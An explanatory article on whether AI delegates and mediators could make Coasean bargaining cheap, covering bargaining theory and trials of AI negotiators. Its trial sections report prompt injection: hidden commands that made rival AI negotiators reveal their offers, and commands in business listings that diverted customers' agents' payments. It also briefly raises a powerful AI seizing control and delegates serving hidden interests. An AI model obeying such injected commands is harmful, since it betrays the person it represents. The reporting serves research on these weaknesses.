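# A society organised around AI-assisted cooperation: its prospects, and whether it would emerge gradually or be imposed

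## What is meant by a society organised around AI-assisted cooperation?

A society organised around AI-assisted cooperation is a proposed social order in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do most of the work of finding, negotiating and checking agreements between people, firms and governments. Bargaining would settle many of the conflicts that force, wealth or official command settle today. No such society exists. Its proponents build on the economist Ronald Coase's argument about quarrels between neighbours in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). They think AI could greatly reduce the main obstacle he found to settling such quarrels by agreement, which is the effort and expense of bargaining. Whether they are right depends partly on economics and partly on power, since people who can take what they want have less reason to bargain for it.

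### A factory and its neighbours

The standard example in this literature is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Suppose the smoke costs them $100,000 a year in illness and lost rent, and a filter would cost the owner $60,000 a year.

The owner may carry on. He employs half the street and rents homes to much of the rest, so anyone who complains risks a job or a home. He has raw power, which here means the ability to get one's way without others' consent, by force or by control of what they need. Nobody installs the filter, although it costs $40,000 less than the harm it would prevent.

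The town council could also ban coal fires in factories. Its by-laws, together with the inspectors and fines behind them, form an institution, which is a lasting set of rules, with some means of enforcing them, that shapes how people deal with one another. The ban protects tenants who could never have faced the owner alone. But it also binds a works on the edge of town whose smoke drifts over empty fields. Coase complained that officials end up enforcing general regulations in cases where they plainly do not fit. Getting the ban passed is also difficult, because every household enjoys the clean air whether or not it joined the campaign. This is a collective action problem, in which a group would gain if all its members acted, but each member gains by leaving the effort to others.

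The remaining solution is bargaining. If the law allows the smoke, the neighbours can pool their money and offer the owner $80,000 a year to run a filter. He is $20,000 better off and so are they. Economists call such a deal a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the owner installs the filter at his own expense, because buying their consent to the smoke would cost him at least $100,000. The factory gets a filter under either law, but the law determines who pays for it.

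A Pareto improvement is measured against a starting point, regardless of how that starting point came about. Suppose the owner had no legal right to smoke, but the tenants were too frightened to sue him. The same $80,000 payment would still leave both sides better off than they were with the smoke. By this standard, paying a ransom is an improvement on the threatened harm, so a society could be full of mutually beneficial deals and still be very unequal.

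A deal that would benefit everyone can fail because one party cannot be trusted to keep it later. This is a commitment problem. Suppose the owner takes the neighbours' money in January and promises to run the filter all year. Once he has the money, he saves by switching the filter off. If the neighbours foresee this and have no way to check or to sue, they keep their money and the smoke continues. A court can usually solve this problem between neighbours, but no court has the same power over sovereign states. *freeing thucydides*, an essay on rivalry between great powers, gives the example of disarmament. Rivals could all save money by cutting their armies, but a country that disarms first has only the others' word that they will not exploit its weakness. A government's promises to its own subjects raise a similar problem, because it controls the courts that would have to enforce them. There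 is some experimental evidence that this obstacle matters. In the laboratory study *The Political Coase Theorem*, players with more ways to bind themselves reached better outcomes for the group, even when binding themselves meant giving up political power.

### Coase's argument and his own warning about it

Coase argued that economists should treat harm as running both ways, rather than from a wrongdoer to a victim. A factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the choice is about which harm to allow. He gave the example of cattle straying onto a farmer's land. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and two steers destroy 3 tons a year while three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay that $3, so he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer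 him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him the same under both laws, so he ends up with the same herd.

Bargaining can also find solutions that a simple compensation rule would miss. Coase imagines a plot where $10 of work yields a $12 crop, a gain of $2 to the farmer, while the cattle-raiser pays $3 for the damage his animals do there. The farmer would leave the plot idle for any payment over $2, and the cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for this. In a similar case, Coase left the exact payment to the "shrewdness" of the two bargainers. He observed that the payment affects who is richer but not how anyone uses the land.

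Later economists turned this reasoning into the "Coase theorem". According to Medema's (2020) history of the idea, the theorem holds that if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, resources will go to an efficient use however the law first distributes the rights to them. The stronger claim, that the *same* efficient outcome will result whoever starts with the rights, also requires roughly that people's wealth not affect how much they want the thing at stake or how much they can bid for it. Those conditions are hard to meet, since a family short of rent money may sell its clean air for a sum that a rich family would refuse.

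The most important condition for the AI proposal is the one about transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing a deal. In the factory case, somebody has to trace every household downwind, ask each how much the smoke costs it, negotiate a price with the owner, collect the money and inspect the filter. If this work costs $50,000 a year, the deal is not worth making and the smoke continues, because the filter is worth only $40,000 a year more than it costs.

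Coase knew that such costs exist in real life. He called the assumption that they are absent "very unrealistic" in the article that made it famous, and he took some of his examples from real disputes. Essential Scholars (2023) mention one of the best known, *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), which concerned a London confectioner's heavy machinery. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies in which transacting is costly. The law matters a great deal in those economies because bargaining around a badly placed legal right is usually too expensive, so people mostly live with the rights the law has given them.

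Coase did not conclude that private bargains are better than the alternatives. A firm replaces many small bargains with a manager's orders. A government can regulate, which Coase thought especially likely to help when smoke affects many people, as it normally does. Sometimes doing nothing costs least. He wanted economists to compare the costs of each arrangement case by case.

In these terms, the AI proposal is that bargaining is about to become much cheaper. If software could negotiate for ten thousand households at trivial expense, bargaining might settle cases that now fall to a regulator or to nobody. But such software will probably make inspecting, monitoring and giving orders cheap as well, and Coase's reasoning does not show whether these or bargaining will gain more.

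### What "organised around" adds

A society is organised around AI-assisted cooperation only if AI systems are the normal means by which people settle conflicts of interest, from street noise to treaties. Two kinds of system recur in the proposals: AI delegates, which each negotiate or act for one person or organisation, and AI mediators, which serve all the parties without representing any of them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a design that combines the two. Delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can receive confidential information from each side without passing it on, and then bring a proposed deal back to the people they represent.

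Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest account of daily life under such a system. Krier leads a policy team at the AI company Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the delegate of a family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter the street, and a delivery lorry's delegate works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's delegates drop the price to clear the way. In another example, a factory wants to raise its emissions, and the delegates of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the increase. This would allow the bargain in the earlier factory story to happen without the collective action problem.

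The state would still have to enforce agreements. If the haulage company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. Krier also leaves it to the state to forbid and prevent acts that cannot be bargained over, such as deliberately releasing a deadly pathogen. Somebody must decide who starts with which rights, for example a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls this a constitutional choice. He would begin from the rights that centuries of law have laid down and leave changes to democratic politics. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have residents vote as equals, so that the richest bidder does not automatically win.

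"Cooperation" therefore describes the everyday dealings of such a society, which would still be backed by compulsion, as they are in any market economy. The AI-assisted society would differ in how many of those dealings people could settle by agreement.

### Three versions of the idea

Krier's version centres on the individual. Each person has a delegate, competition between providers keeps the delegates loyal, and the state's role shrinks to guaranteeing rights and contracts.

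The researcher Nora Ammann proposes coalitions of people and AI systems in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay she wrote with the language model Claude Opus 4.5. These coalitions would be good at finding Pareto improvements and would spend part of the gains on defence and public goods, until joining them was more attractive than attacking them. They are her remedy for two outcomes she fears, domination by one actor and unchecked competition that erodes whatever does not help anyone win.

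In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Eric Drexler expects AI to increase what the world can produce so much that fighting over shares loses much of its appeal. Rivals could then deploy defences that each side can verify through structured transparency, which reveals only the information needed to check an agreement and keeps the rest secret.

The three have much in common, and Ammann cites the other two as kindred. They disagree most sharply about what AI systems are. Ammann treats them as possible members of the coalition, and so has to explain why an AI more powerful than any human would join it rather than seize control. Drexler treats AI as a resource that institutions can direct through limited tasks, without needing systems that pursue their own aims. He grants that people may build such systems anyway, in which case he faces the same problem as Ammann.

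They also differ over what restrains the strong. Krier's bargains mostly take place inside a country with working courts, and he discusses disputes between states only as a distant possibility. Drexler is mainly concerned with great powers that have no court above them, so verified defence must provide the restraint that law provides in Krier's account. Ammann relies on the coalition's own strength, and concedes that her plan fails against an actor with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

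### Two separate questions

One question is whether such a society would weaken raw power. It might do so by letting weak parties combine, or by making threats costly to carry out. It might equally leave the strong as strong as before and spare everyone the waste of fighting. For example, *freeing thucydides* suggests that AI systems might enforce a lasting peace between great powers on terms that simply reflect who held the weapons when the deal was made. Forethought also warns that tools which help large groups resist exploitation could help a small group plot a coup.

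The other question is how the change would come. It would be gradual if people, firms and governments each adopted the new practices piece by piece because they found them useful, without central direction. Krier expects something like this, beginning with office thermostats and household chores. It would be imposed if a government, a ruling group or an outside power designed the new rules and made others live under them. Answering one question does not answer the other. Delegates could spread through the factory's town by free choice while the owner buys a far better one than his tenants can afford. Or a government could force him to bargain and give the neighbours the right to clean air before talks begin, which would quickly take away much of his power.

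"Gradual" describes pace and "imposed" describes consent, so the two are not exact opposites. The American states created a federal government by agreement and gave it control of armed force, a large step that fits neither label neatly. *freeing thucydides* expects small early agreements between powers to grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very fast.

Most of the proposals mix the two routes. Krier presents his system as voluntary exchange, but one of his remedies for homeowners who name an absurd price to block a building is a recurring tax on that price, which they could not decline. He also suggests that governments may have to guarantee everyone a delegate. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues for strategic pressure on rival powers to overcome the inertia and habits that keep them from agreements good for both sides. A government that signs under such pressure may be better off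 and still reasonably say that it had little choice.

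## How could AI make agreements cheaper, and what would still block them?

Krier expects AI delegates to make bargaining almost free. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) similarly think that agents which search, negotiate and transact for people will cut transaction costs dramatically, although they leave open whether people will be better off overall. These costs come from several different jobs, and AI is closer to doing some of them than others. Even if all those jobs cost nothing, people would often have good reasons to hide what they want, which would remain an obstacle to agreement.

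One of Krier's cases shows both difficulties. A developer wants to build an ugly building in a residential street. Today the outcome depends largely on who has more influence over the planning authority. Krier would have the developer's agent find the price at which every homeowner would agree, and the building would go up only if the site were worth that much to the developer. Suppose the street has ten homeowners.

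### One agreement, stage by stage

The developer first has to find out whom the building would affect, and whether he could build somewhere that people would mind less. Forethought sketches a kind of automatic matchmaking for this stage, called "background networking". Each person lets an AI system read their posts, searches and chatbot history and condense them into a private profile of what they want. A registry compares the profiles and shows each side only enough to judge whether a match is worth pursuing. Forethought thinks today's systems could start doing this, but it has no settled answer to the privacy problem. Companies and governments can use the profiles for surveillance if they are easy to search, but hiding them from everyone would let criminals use the registry to find each other.

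Next, somebody has to learn what each homeowner wants. One may care about losing the light in her kitchen, while another works nights and dreads two years of drilling. An AI delegate would interview its owner and ask more questions when something important came up that it could not judge. Forethought also describes a facilitator for groups of 3 to 300 people. It talks to each person privately, maps where they agree and disagree, proposes a next step and revises it as people complain. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024, already does a version of this.

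Making a delegate loyal is harder. AI systems can end up pleasing their users in the moment, and Forethought considers making them serve a person's deeper interests an unsolved problem. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser. For example, a homeowner who got her delegate free from a property website might reasonably wonder whether it was putting the website's interests ahead of hers.

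The delegates then negotiate through the neutral mediator, which looks for terms that everyone would accept. It might find that a lower roof and a ban on drilling before noon would satisfy two of the homeowners and cost less than paying them compensation. Forethought considers current systems good enough for low-stakes experiments, such as setting an office thermostat, but not secure enough for negotiations where a leak or a manipulated mediator would do serious damage.

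Once the parties have a deal, they need to check that everyone keeps it, which is harder when a promise depends on private information. Suppose the developer promises the homeowners a tenth of his profit above $1 million. They cannot tell whether he has paid enough without seeing his accounts, and he does not want competitors to learn what he pays his suppliers. Structured transparency would let the homeowners check the payment without seeing the accounts themselves. In Forethought's version, both sides hire an AI auditor and agree on the question it will answer, which here is whether the developer has paid the full tenth. The auditor reads all his records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both sides the same report, with its answer, how good its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Afterwards, the auditor's operator deletes the developer's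 data.

Such an auditor would have to be extremely reliable. It would need to recognise forged records, because the developer might prepare a false set of books. Both sides would also want proof that the machine was running the agreed program and was not leaking or keeping the data. Forethought suggests legal and financial audits as possible early uses.

Finally, the parties may end up in a dispute. Say three homeowners complain that drilling started at eight in the morning, while the builder's log shows that it started at noon. Under Forethought's arbitration sketch, both sides would have confirmed an AI adjudicator's reading of the contract before signing it. The adjudicator would now collect records, interview both sides, explain its ruling and release money that the developer had deposited in advance. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper review, pay more for human auditors, or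 eventually go to court. However, AI systems cannot yet weigh conflicting digital evidence about a physical event, such as when drilling started. Nobody can yet prove that an adjudicator is neutral either, and its rulings will have little effect unless courts recognise them or the contract can carry them out automatically.

Forethought lists its tools roughly in order of how achievable they are, with group facilitation first and confidential verification last. If that order is right, AI will make agreements easier to reach before it makes compliance easier to check. This would favour agreements where anyone can see a breach, such as a limit on a building's height, over promises about a company's accounts or a rival state's weapons.

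### Why homeowners would overstate their price

Even if engineers solve all of these problems, the developer will still need ten signatures, so a homeowner who would accept $30,000 may ask for $300,000. Economists call her a holdout, someone who tries to get more money by withholding consent that everyone else needs.

Krier's first remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software combines the numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, all the homeowners receive the same "common clearing price". Krier argues that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum. An inflated number might make the deal fail, and it cannot increase anyone's payment, because everybody gets the common price.

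That last step fails for whoever has the highest minimum. A common price that all ten accept must be at least as high as the highest number entered. Suppose the highest true minimum is $50,000 and the developer would pay up to $60,000 each. If that homeowner enters $55,000 instead of $50,000, the price everyone gets rises from $50,000 to $55,000. She loses by exaggerating only if she goes past the developer's limit, which she has to guess. None of the homeowners knows in advance who is highest, but each can reason that her number affects the price only if it is the highest, and that a little padding would then get her more money. So they all have a reason to pad, and sometimes this will push the price past the developer's limit and lose them a deal they all wanted.

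The homeowners would gain nothing by lying if the numbers they gave could not affect the price. The developer could offer each of them a fixed $60,000 and let them privately accept or refuse. But the deal would fail if a single homeowner needed more than $60,000 to agree, even if the other nine would have been happy with $20,000.

### What no mediator can guarantee

Better software would not remove this trade-off, which can arise even between one buyer and one seller. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) models a sale in which each side knows what an object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale makes sense. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure exists under which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it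 more, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to add money.

They illustrate this with a buyer and a seller whose values for an object are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. If each expects the other to bargain shrewdly, the seller asks for two-thirds of his value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of hers plus 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45, and a buyer who values it at 0.5 offers about 0.42. They do not trade, although a price of 0.4 would have suited both. With these strategies, they trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. No other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average.

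The loss in this example is modest because the deals that fail are those with the least to gain, and the pair still get about 84% of the possible benefit. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that even a price fixed in advance loses at most half the gains, provided the median buyer's value is above the median seller's cost. An AI mediator that helped two neighbours get this much of the benefit would be useful.

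A more intelligent mediator would still be bound by the theorem if it had to rely on what the parties told it. In any bargaining game, however complicated, a mediator could reach the same result by asking everyone for their true values and playing the strategies they would have used. Economists call this the revelation principle. So if no scheme based on honest reports can meet all the conditions, no other procedure can. Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes gain by misleading its mediator, and aims for a design in which this is rare or does not help much. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, still treats private information as a serious obstacle in negotiations ranging from patents to international agreements.

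Competition reduces the problem. Gresik and Satterthwaite's *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* shows that the expected loss falls as more buyers and sellers join a market. The delivery lorry in Krier's example can take another route if one street charges too much. Matchmaking that found the developer twenty other streets might therefore help him more than a brilliant negotiator would. But if he needs everyone's consent, each additional person makes a deal less likely.

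### Why large groups fail to agree

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. They proved that, under very mild conditions, when people's values are private and independent, the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

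To see why, suppose the building would impose a private cost on each of the ten homeowners, and that this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer can pay 0.6 each, or 6 in total. The homeowners' costs add up to 5 on average, and they come to less than 6 about 86% of the time, so the project is usually worth doing. But if the developer offers everyone 0.6, each homeowner has a 60% chance of accepting, and all ten accept with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Larger groups do even worse, while a majority vote on the same offer does better:

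| Homeowners | Project is worth doing | All accept 0.6 | More than half accept 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 50 | 99% | less than 1 in 100 billion | 90% |

The developer could instead base each homeowner's payment on the costs they report. But homeowners can exaggerate, so to get honest reports the scheme has to pay them more than their true costs. In this example, the extra payments are on average as large as the costs. The developer's 6 is therefore enough only if the true costs total 3 on average in the cases where he builds, and costs that low are rare. With ten homeowners, the best voluntary scheme without outside money succeeds about 3.4% of the time, calculated using Myerson and Satterthwaite's method.

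These figures depend on how much the developer can afford. If he could pay 0.95 each, all ten would accept about 60% of the time, but with a hundred homeowners the chance would be back to 0.6%. If he could pay 1 each, nobody would refuse. Unanimous bargaining can therefore still work in small groups, or when the gains are large enough for the developer to satisfy even the person who minds most.

American oil fields provide some evidence from outside the models. Companies with wells on the same field generally agreed that running it as a single unit would be efficient. Yet Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, cite research finding that in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified. They argue that people who would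 gain from a change understate their gains, and people who would lose exaggerate their losses. Only the fear of preventing an agreement restrains them, and this fear fades in a large group because one person's report has so little effect. Lehrer and Neeman conclude that bargaining in large groups either changes almost nothing or becomes coercive.

This is a problem for Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents, which instantly quotes a polluting factory a price. Software can organise the residents, but if they are selling their consent, each still has a reason to exaggerate the harm. If the factory has a right to pollute and they are paying it to stop, each has a reason to understate the harm and let the others pay. Large groups will therefore tend to be left with whatever rights the law already gives them. This is sometimes welcome, as in another of Krier's examples, where a billionaire who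 wants to close a public beach for a party must make an offer to every person who would lose access. If thousands of people use the beach and each can refuse, he will almost never be able to close it.

Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends on people's costs being independent, but in practice they are often related, for example because nobody yet knows how harmful a factory's dust is. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a mediator can then check each claim against the others, and that large groups can reach efficient deals. An AI system with a lot of data on similar households might be good at this. But Pesendorfer's most profitable scheme pays people who mind a lot only if *everyone* reports minding a lot. A homeowner with an unusual lung condition would have to accept a tiny chance of a huge payment instead of ordinary compensation.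 Lehrer and Neeman also doubt that such schemes would work in large groups, partly because tracking how each person's situation relates to everyone else's would be too complicated. AI could weaken that objection, but it would not make such unlikely payments more acceptable.

### Overriding a refusal

Majority rule avoids the holdout problem because no single homeowner can block the project. If the price is fixed at 0.6 each, exaggerating cannot raise it, so people may as well vote honestly. As the table shows, the chance of a yes rises with the size of the group. But the homeowners who lose the vote still have to live with the building, and a majority can approve a project that does more harm than good. Suppose six homeowners have costs of 0.5 and the other four have costs of 0.95. The six vote yes, and the other four lose 0.35 each. The project is approved even though the homeowners' costs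 total 6.8 and the developer is paying only 6.

The town could instead use taxes to pay whatever it takes to keep everyone honest and willing. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy needed for one buyer and one seller. For the ten homeowners, the same calculation gives an average subsidy of about 3.5 each time the project goes ahead, to secure a net benefit of about 1.2. The homeowners receive this money, so it isn't wasted. But the scheme preserves their right to refuse only by making taxpayers contribute whether they agree or not.

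Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, accept that assembling land from many owners requires some coercion, and try to limit it. They would guarantee each owner a payment at least equal to the best estimate, based on other people's information, of what her land is worth to her. Better data could make those estimates more accurate, but an owner who valued her home more than anyone could have guessed would still lose from the sale.

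Krier proposes that homeowners who keep naming absurd prices lose voting weight or pay a recurring tax on the price they claim. At a rate of 5% a year, someone who claims $300,000 would owe $15,000 a year, while someone who honestly claims $30,000 would owe $1,500. This would discourage bluffing. But a homeowner who truly would not accept less than $300,000 would owe as much as a bluffer who claimed the same price, and if she could not afford the tax, she would have to name a lower price.

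Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a building compensate the people who lose by its absence, such as those who end up paying higher rents. This largely reverses the starting rights, since homeowners would have to pay to keep their street as it is. People claiming compensation would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Finally, Krier suggests that residents who want the building could bargain directly with the holdouts. That would be voluntary, but each supporter would prefer the others to pay.

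Giving the decision to one party from the start may work better. Krier complains that airlines apply crude rules about serving nuts because they cannot tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild one and fear many frivolous requests. He imagines delegates negotiating a suitable rule for each flight. If each of the 150 passengers had a veto, they would probably never agree to give up the nuts. But the airline decides, so an allergic passenger needs only the airline's agreement. Travellers who dislike the result can also switch airlines more easily than residents who dislike a town council's decisions can move away.

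### Costs that carry information

Some transaction costs are useful. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site pointed out that the effort someone puts into a request can show how much they want what they're asking for. A tailored job application was a sign of real interest when it took an evening to write. Now that AI can produce hundreds, employers have more to read and learn less from each one. The reader added that AI interviewers might repair some of the damage, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

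Delay can be informative in the same way. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984), people who expect to gain more from a deal are more impatient and settle sooner, so waiting suggests that someone has less to gain. This information comes out faster when delay hurts people more. If a homeowner turns down good money for six months while her roof leaks, the developer can reasonably conclude that she strongly objects to the building. He would learn much less from an AI delegate that had refused a thousand offers in one morning. But in the same model, people who are hurt more by delay do worse in bargaining, so quick, easy negotiation could help someone who needs money soon.

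Designers can restore a deterrent, for instance by charging a small deposit for each job application. Krier's tax on claimed prices does something similar. But a $50 deposit deters an unemployed applicant far more than a wealthy one, whereas an evening's work on an application requires roughly the same effort from both.

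## What have trials of AI mediators and negotiators shown?

AI mediators have helped small groups agree on statements about politics, and AI delegates have closed large numbers of deals, nearly all of them simulated. The side with the stronger model usually got better terms. In a trial among one AI company's staff, the people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Very little was at stake in these trials, so they are better evidence of whether the tools work than of how they would perform in hard bargaining.

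### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named the mediator after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a short paragraph explaining their view. One language model then drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a mock election. In the experiments, the participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group voted again. The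 process took about 15 minutes per question.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group served as its mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they had no round of criticism to help them improve their drafts. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's speed may matter more than this narrow win, because it took seconds while people took several minutes.

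The participants' own views also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by the gap between the shares on either side of the question, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person crossing from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five discussions. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge, which suggests that mediation has an effect beyond exposure to other views. But groups also seemed to converge when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The convergence may therefore be due more to the procedure, in which a mediator consults everyone privately and offers a common draft, than to the AI.

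People in the minority gained influence over the wording. Their opinions made up 29% of the total and had the same weight in the first drafts, but their weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. They also lost some supporters, since the majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

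The experiments provide little evidence about manipulation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine counts rankings because adding up how strongly people feel might reward exaggeration. Rankings make exaggeration less useful, but someone could still misrepresent their views in the opening paragraph. The participants had little reason to try this because the statements decided nothing. The machine also does not check facts, so a misinformed group may get a clear, popular statement that repeats its mistakes.

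Others object to the aim itself, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus, so a system that searches for the most agreeable statement may conflict with the free exchange of reasons he valued. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to maximise, and how to combine people's preferences, already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also warn that such technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. The machine's designers partly answered these objections by saying that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they all stand.

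Agreeing on a statement is only the start of bargaining, though. The factory's owner and neighbours could all endorse a statement that clean air is important without settling who pays for the filter.

### From statements to disputes

Later trials have used disputes closer to ordinary quarrels. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave people a dispute to resolve with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the novices at reducing negative emotion. It also suggested more trade-offs, in which each side gives way on whatever it cares about less. In disputes with much room for such trades, the AI may have helped people find more of the joint gain, but this result was only marginally significant and could easily be chance.

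*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested AI in preparing the parties before they negotiate. People's trust and confidence improved about as much as with human mediators. The AI worked out what people wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the humans. A delegate would need the same skill to interview a homeowner about a new building. However, the study measured how people said they felt shortly afterwards, which doesn't show that they reached better agreements.

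Even with better mediators, people still have a lot to do. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the machine is, participants have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate in their place.

There is some evidence that people can gain by letting an AI negotiate for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI model as their adviser, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than the ones people wrote themselves. But people who only received advice often changed or ignored it, and moved back towards the trades that people make unaided. Delegating avoided this, although *Choose Your Agent* calls the resulting gains only "suggestive". The model was also better than people at these particular games. In other negotiations, people who override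 an AI may know something relevant that it does not, as a homeowner might about her street.

### One model, 253 sets of instructions

In many trials of AI delegates, people take no part in the negotiation itself. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Vaccaro and Caoson, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. The team then ran about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. Every negotiator used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in results came from the instructions.

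The researchers scored the negotiators' instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm negotiators reached a deal more often, which was the main reason they earned more in the tenancy and job negotiations. When they reached a deal, however, they tended to get less out of it, while dominant negotiators got more for themselves but created less value for the pair. The competition did not have people negotiate the same cases with each other, so it cannot show whether AI delegates close more deals than people would.

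Manipulation worked very well. The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that another AI system follows them. The commands made the other negotiator reveal what it might offer. Whenever that negotiator then offered less, the cheating one asked how it was supposed to accept such terms. The person who wrote this entry reported working for a company that provides AI negotiation to major corporations.

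The cheated negotiators gave the entry ratings that put it in the bottom 4%, and because the competition counted these ratings, it did not win overall. Such ratings would do little to help someone whose AI negotiator had been cheated while selling their car. The best all-round entry told its negotiator to prepare thoroughly before the talks and included safeguards against revealing its plans to the other side. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and did well on every measure.

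### Choosing among many offers

A delegate also has to decide whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents replied with offers. A customer might want a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music at the lowest price. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

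When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best matches for each request, some models came very close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than someone who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking the seating. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could not take advantage of having more potential partners, which economic theory suggests should make bargaining work better.

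They also accepted offers far too quickly. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and usually ignored the third almost completely. This favoured the businesses that replied fastest, even if a slower rival was cheaper or better.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, making up reviews, spreading scare stories about rivals or hiding commands in their descriptions. When the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or on small open models, the hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time, so an agent that is hard to trick can still shop badly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer of these faults.

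### When one side has the stronger model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the buyer's budget. To measure the effect of unequal strength, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and paired it with three weaker ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. The weaker models did worse in both roles:

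| Weaker model | Discount it got when buying from DeepSeek-R1 | Discount it gave when selling to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Sellers with a weak model received about 9.5% less than in the even match, and buyers with a weak model paid up to about 2% more. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price, because the seller still has to cover the wholesale cost. In a separate test with six sizes of the same Qwen model, the larger versions generally got better deals as both buyer and seller.

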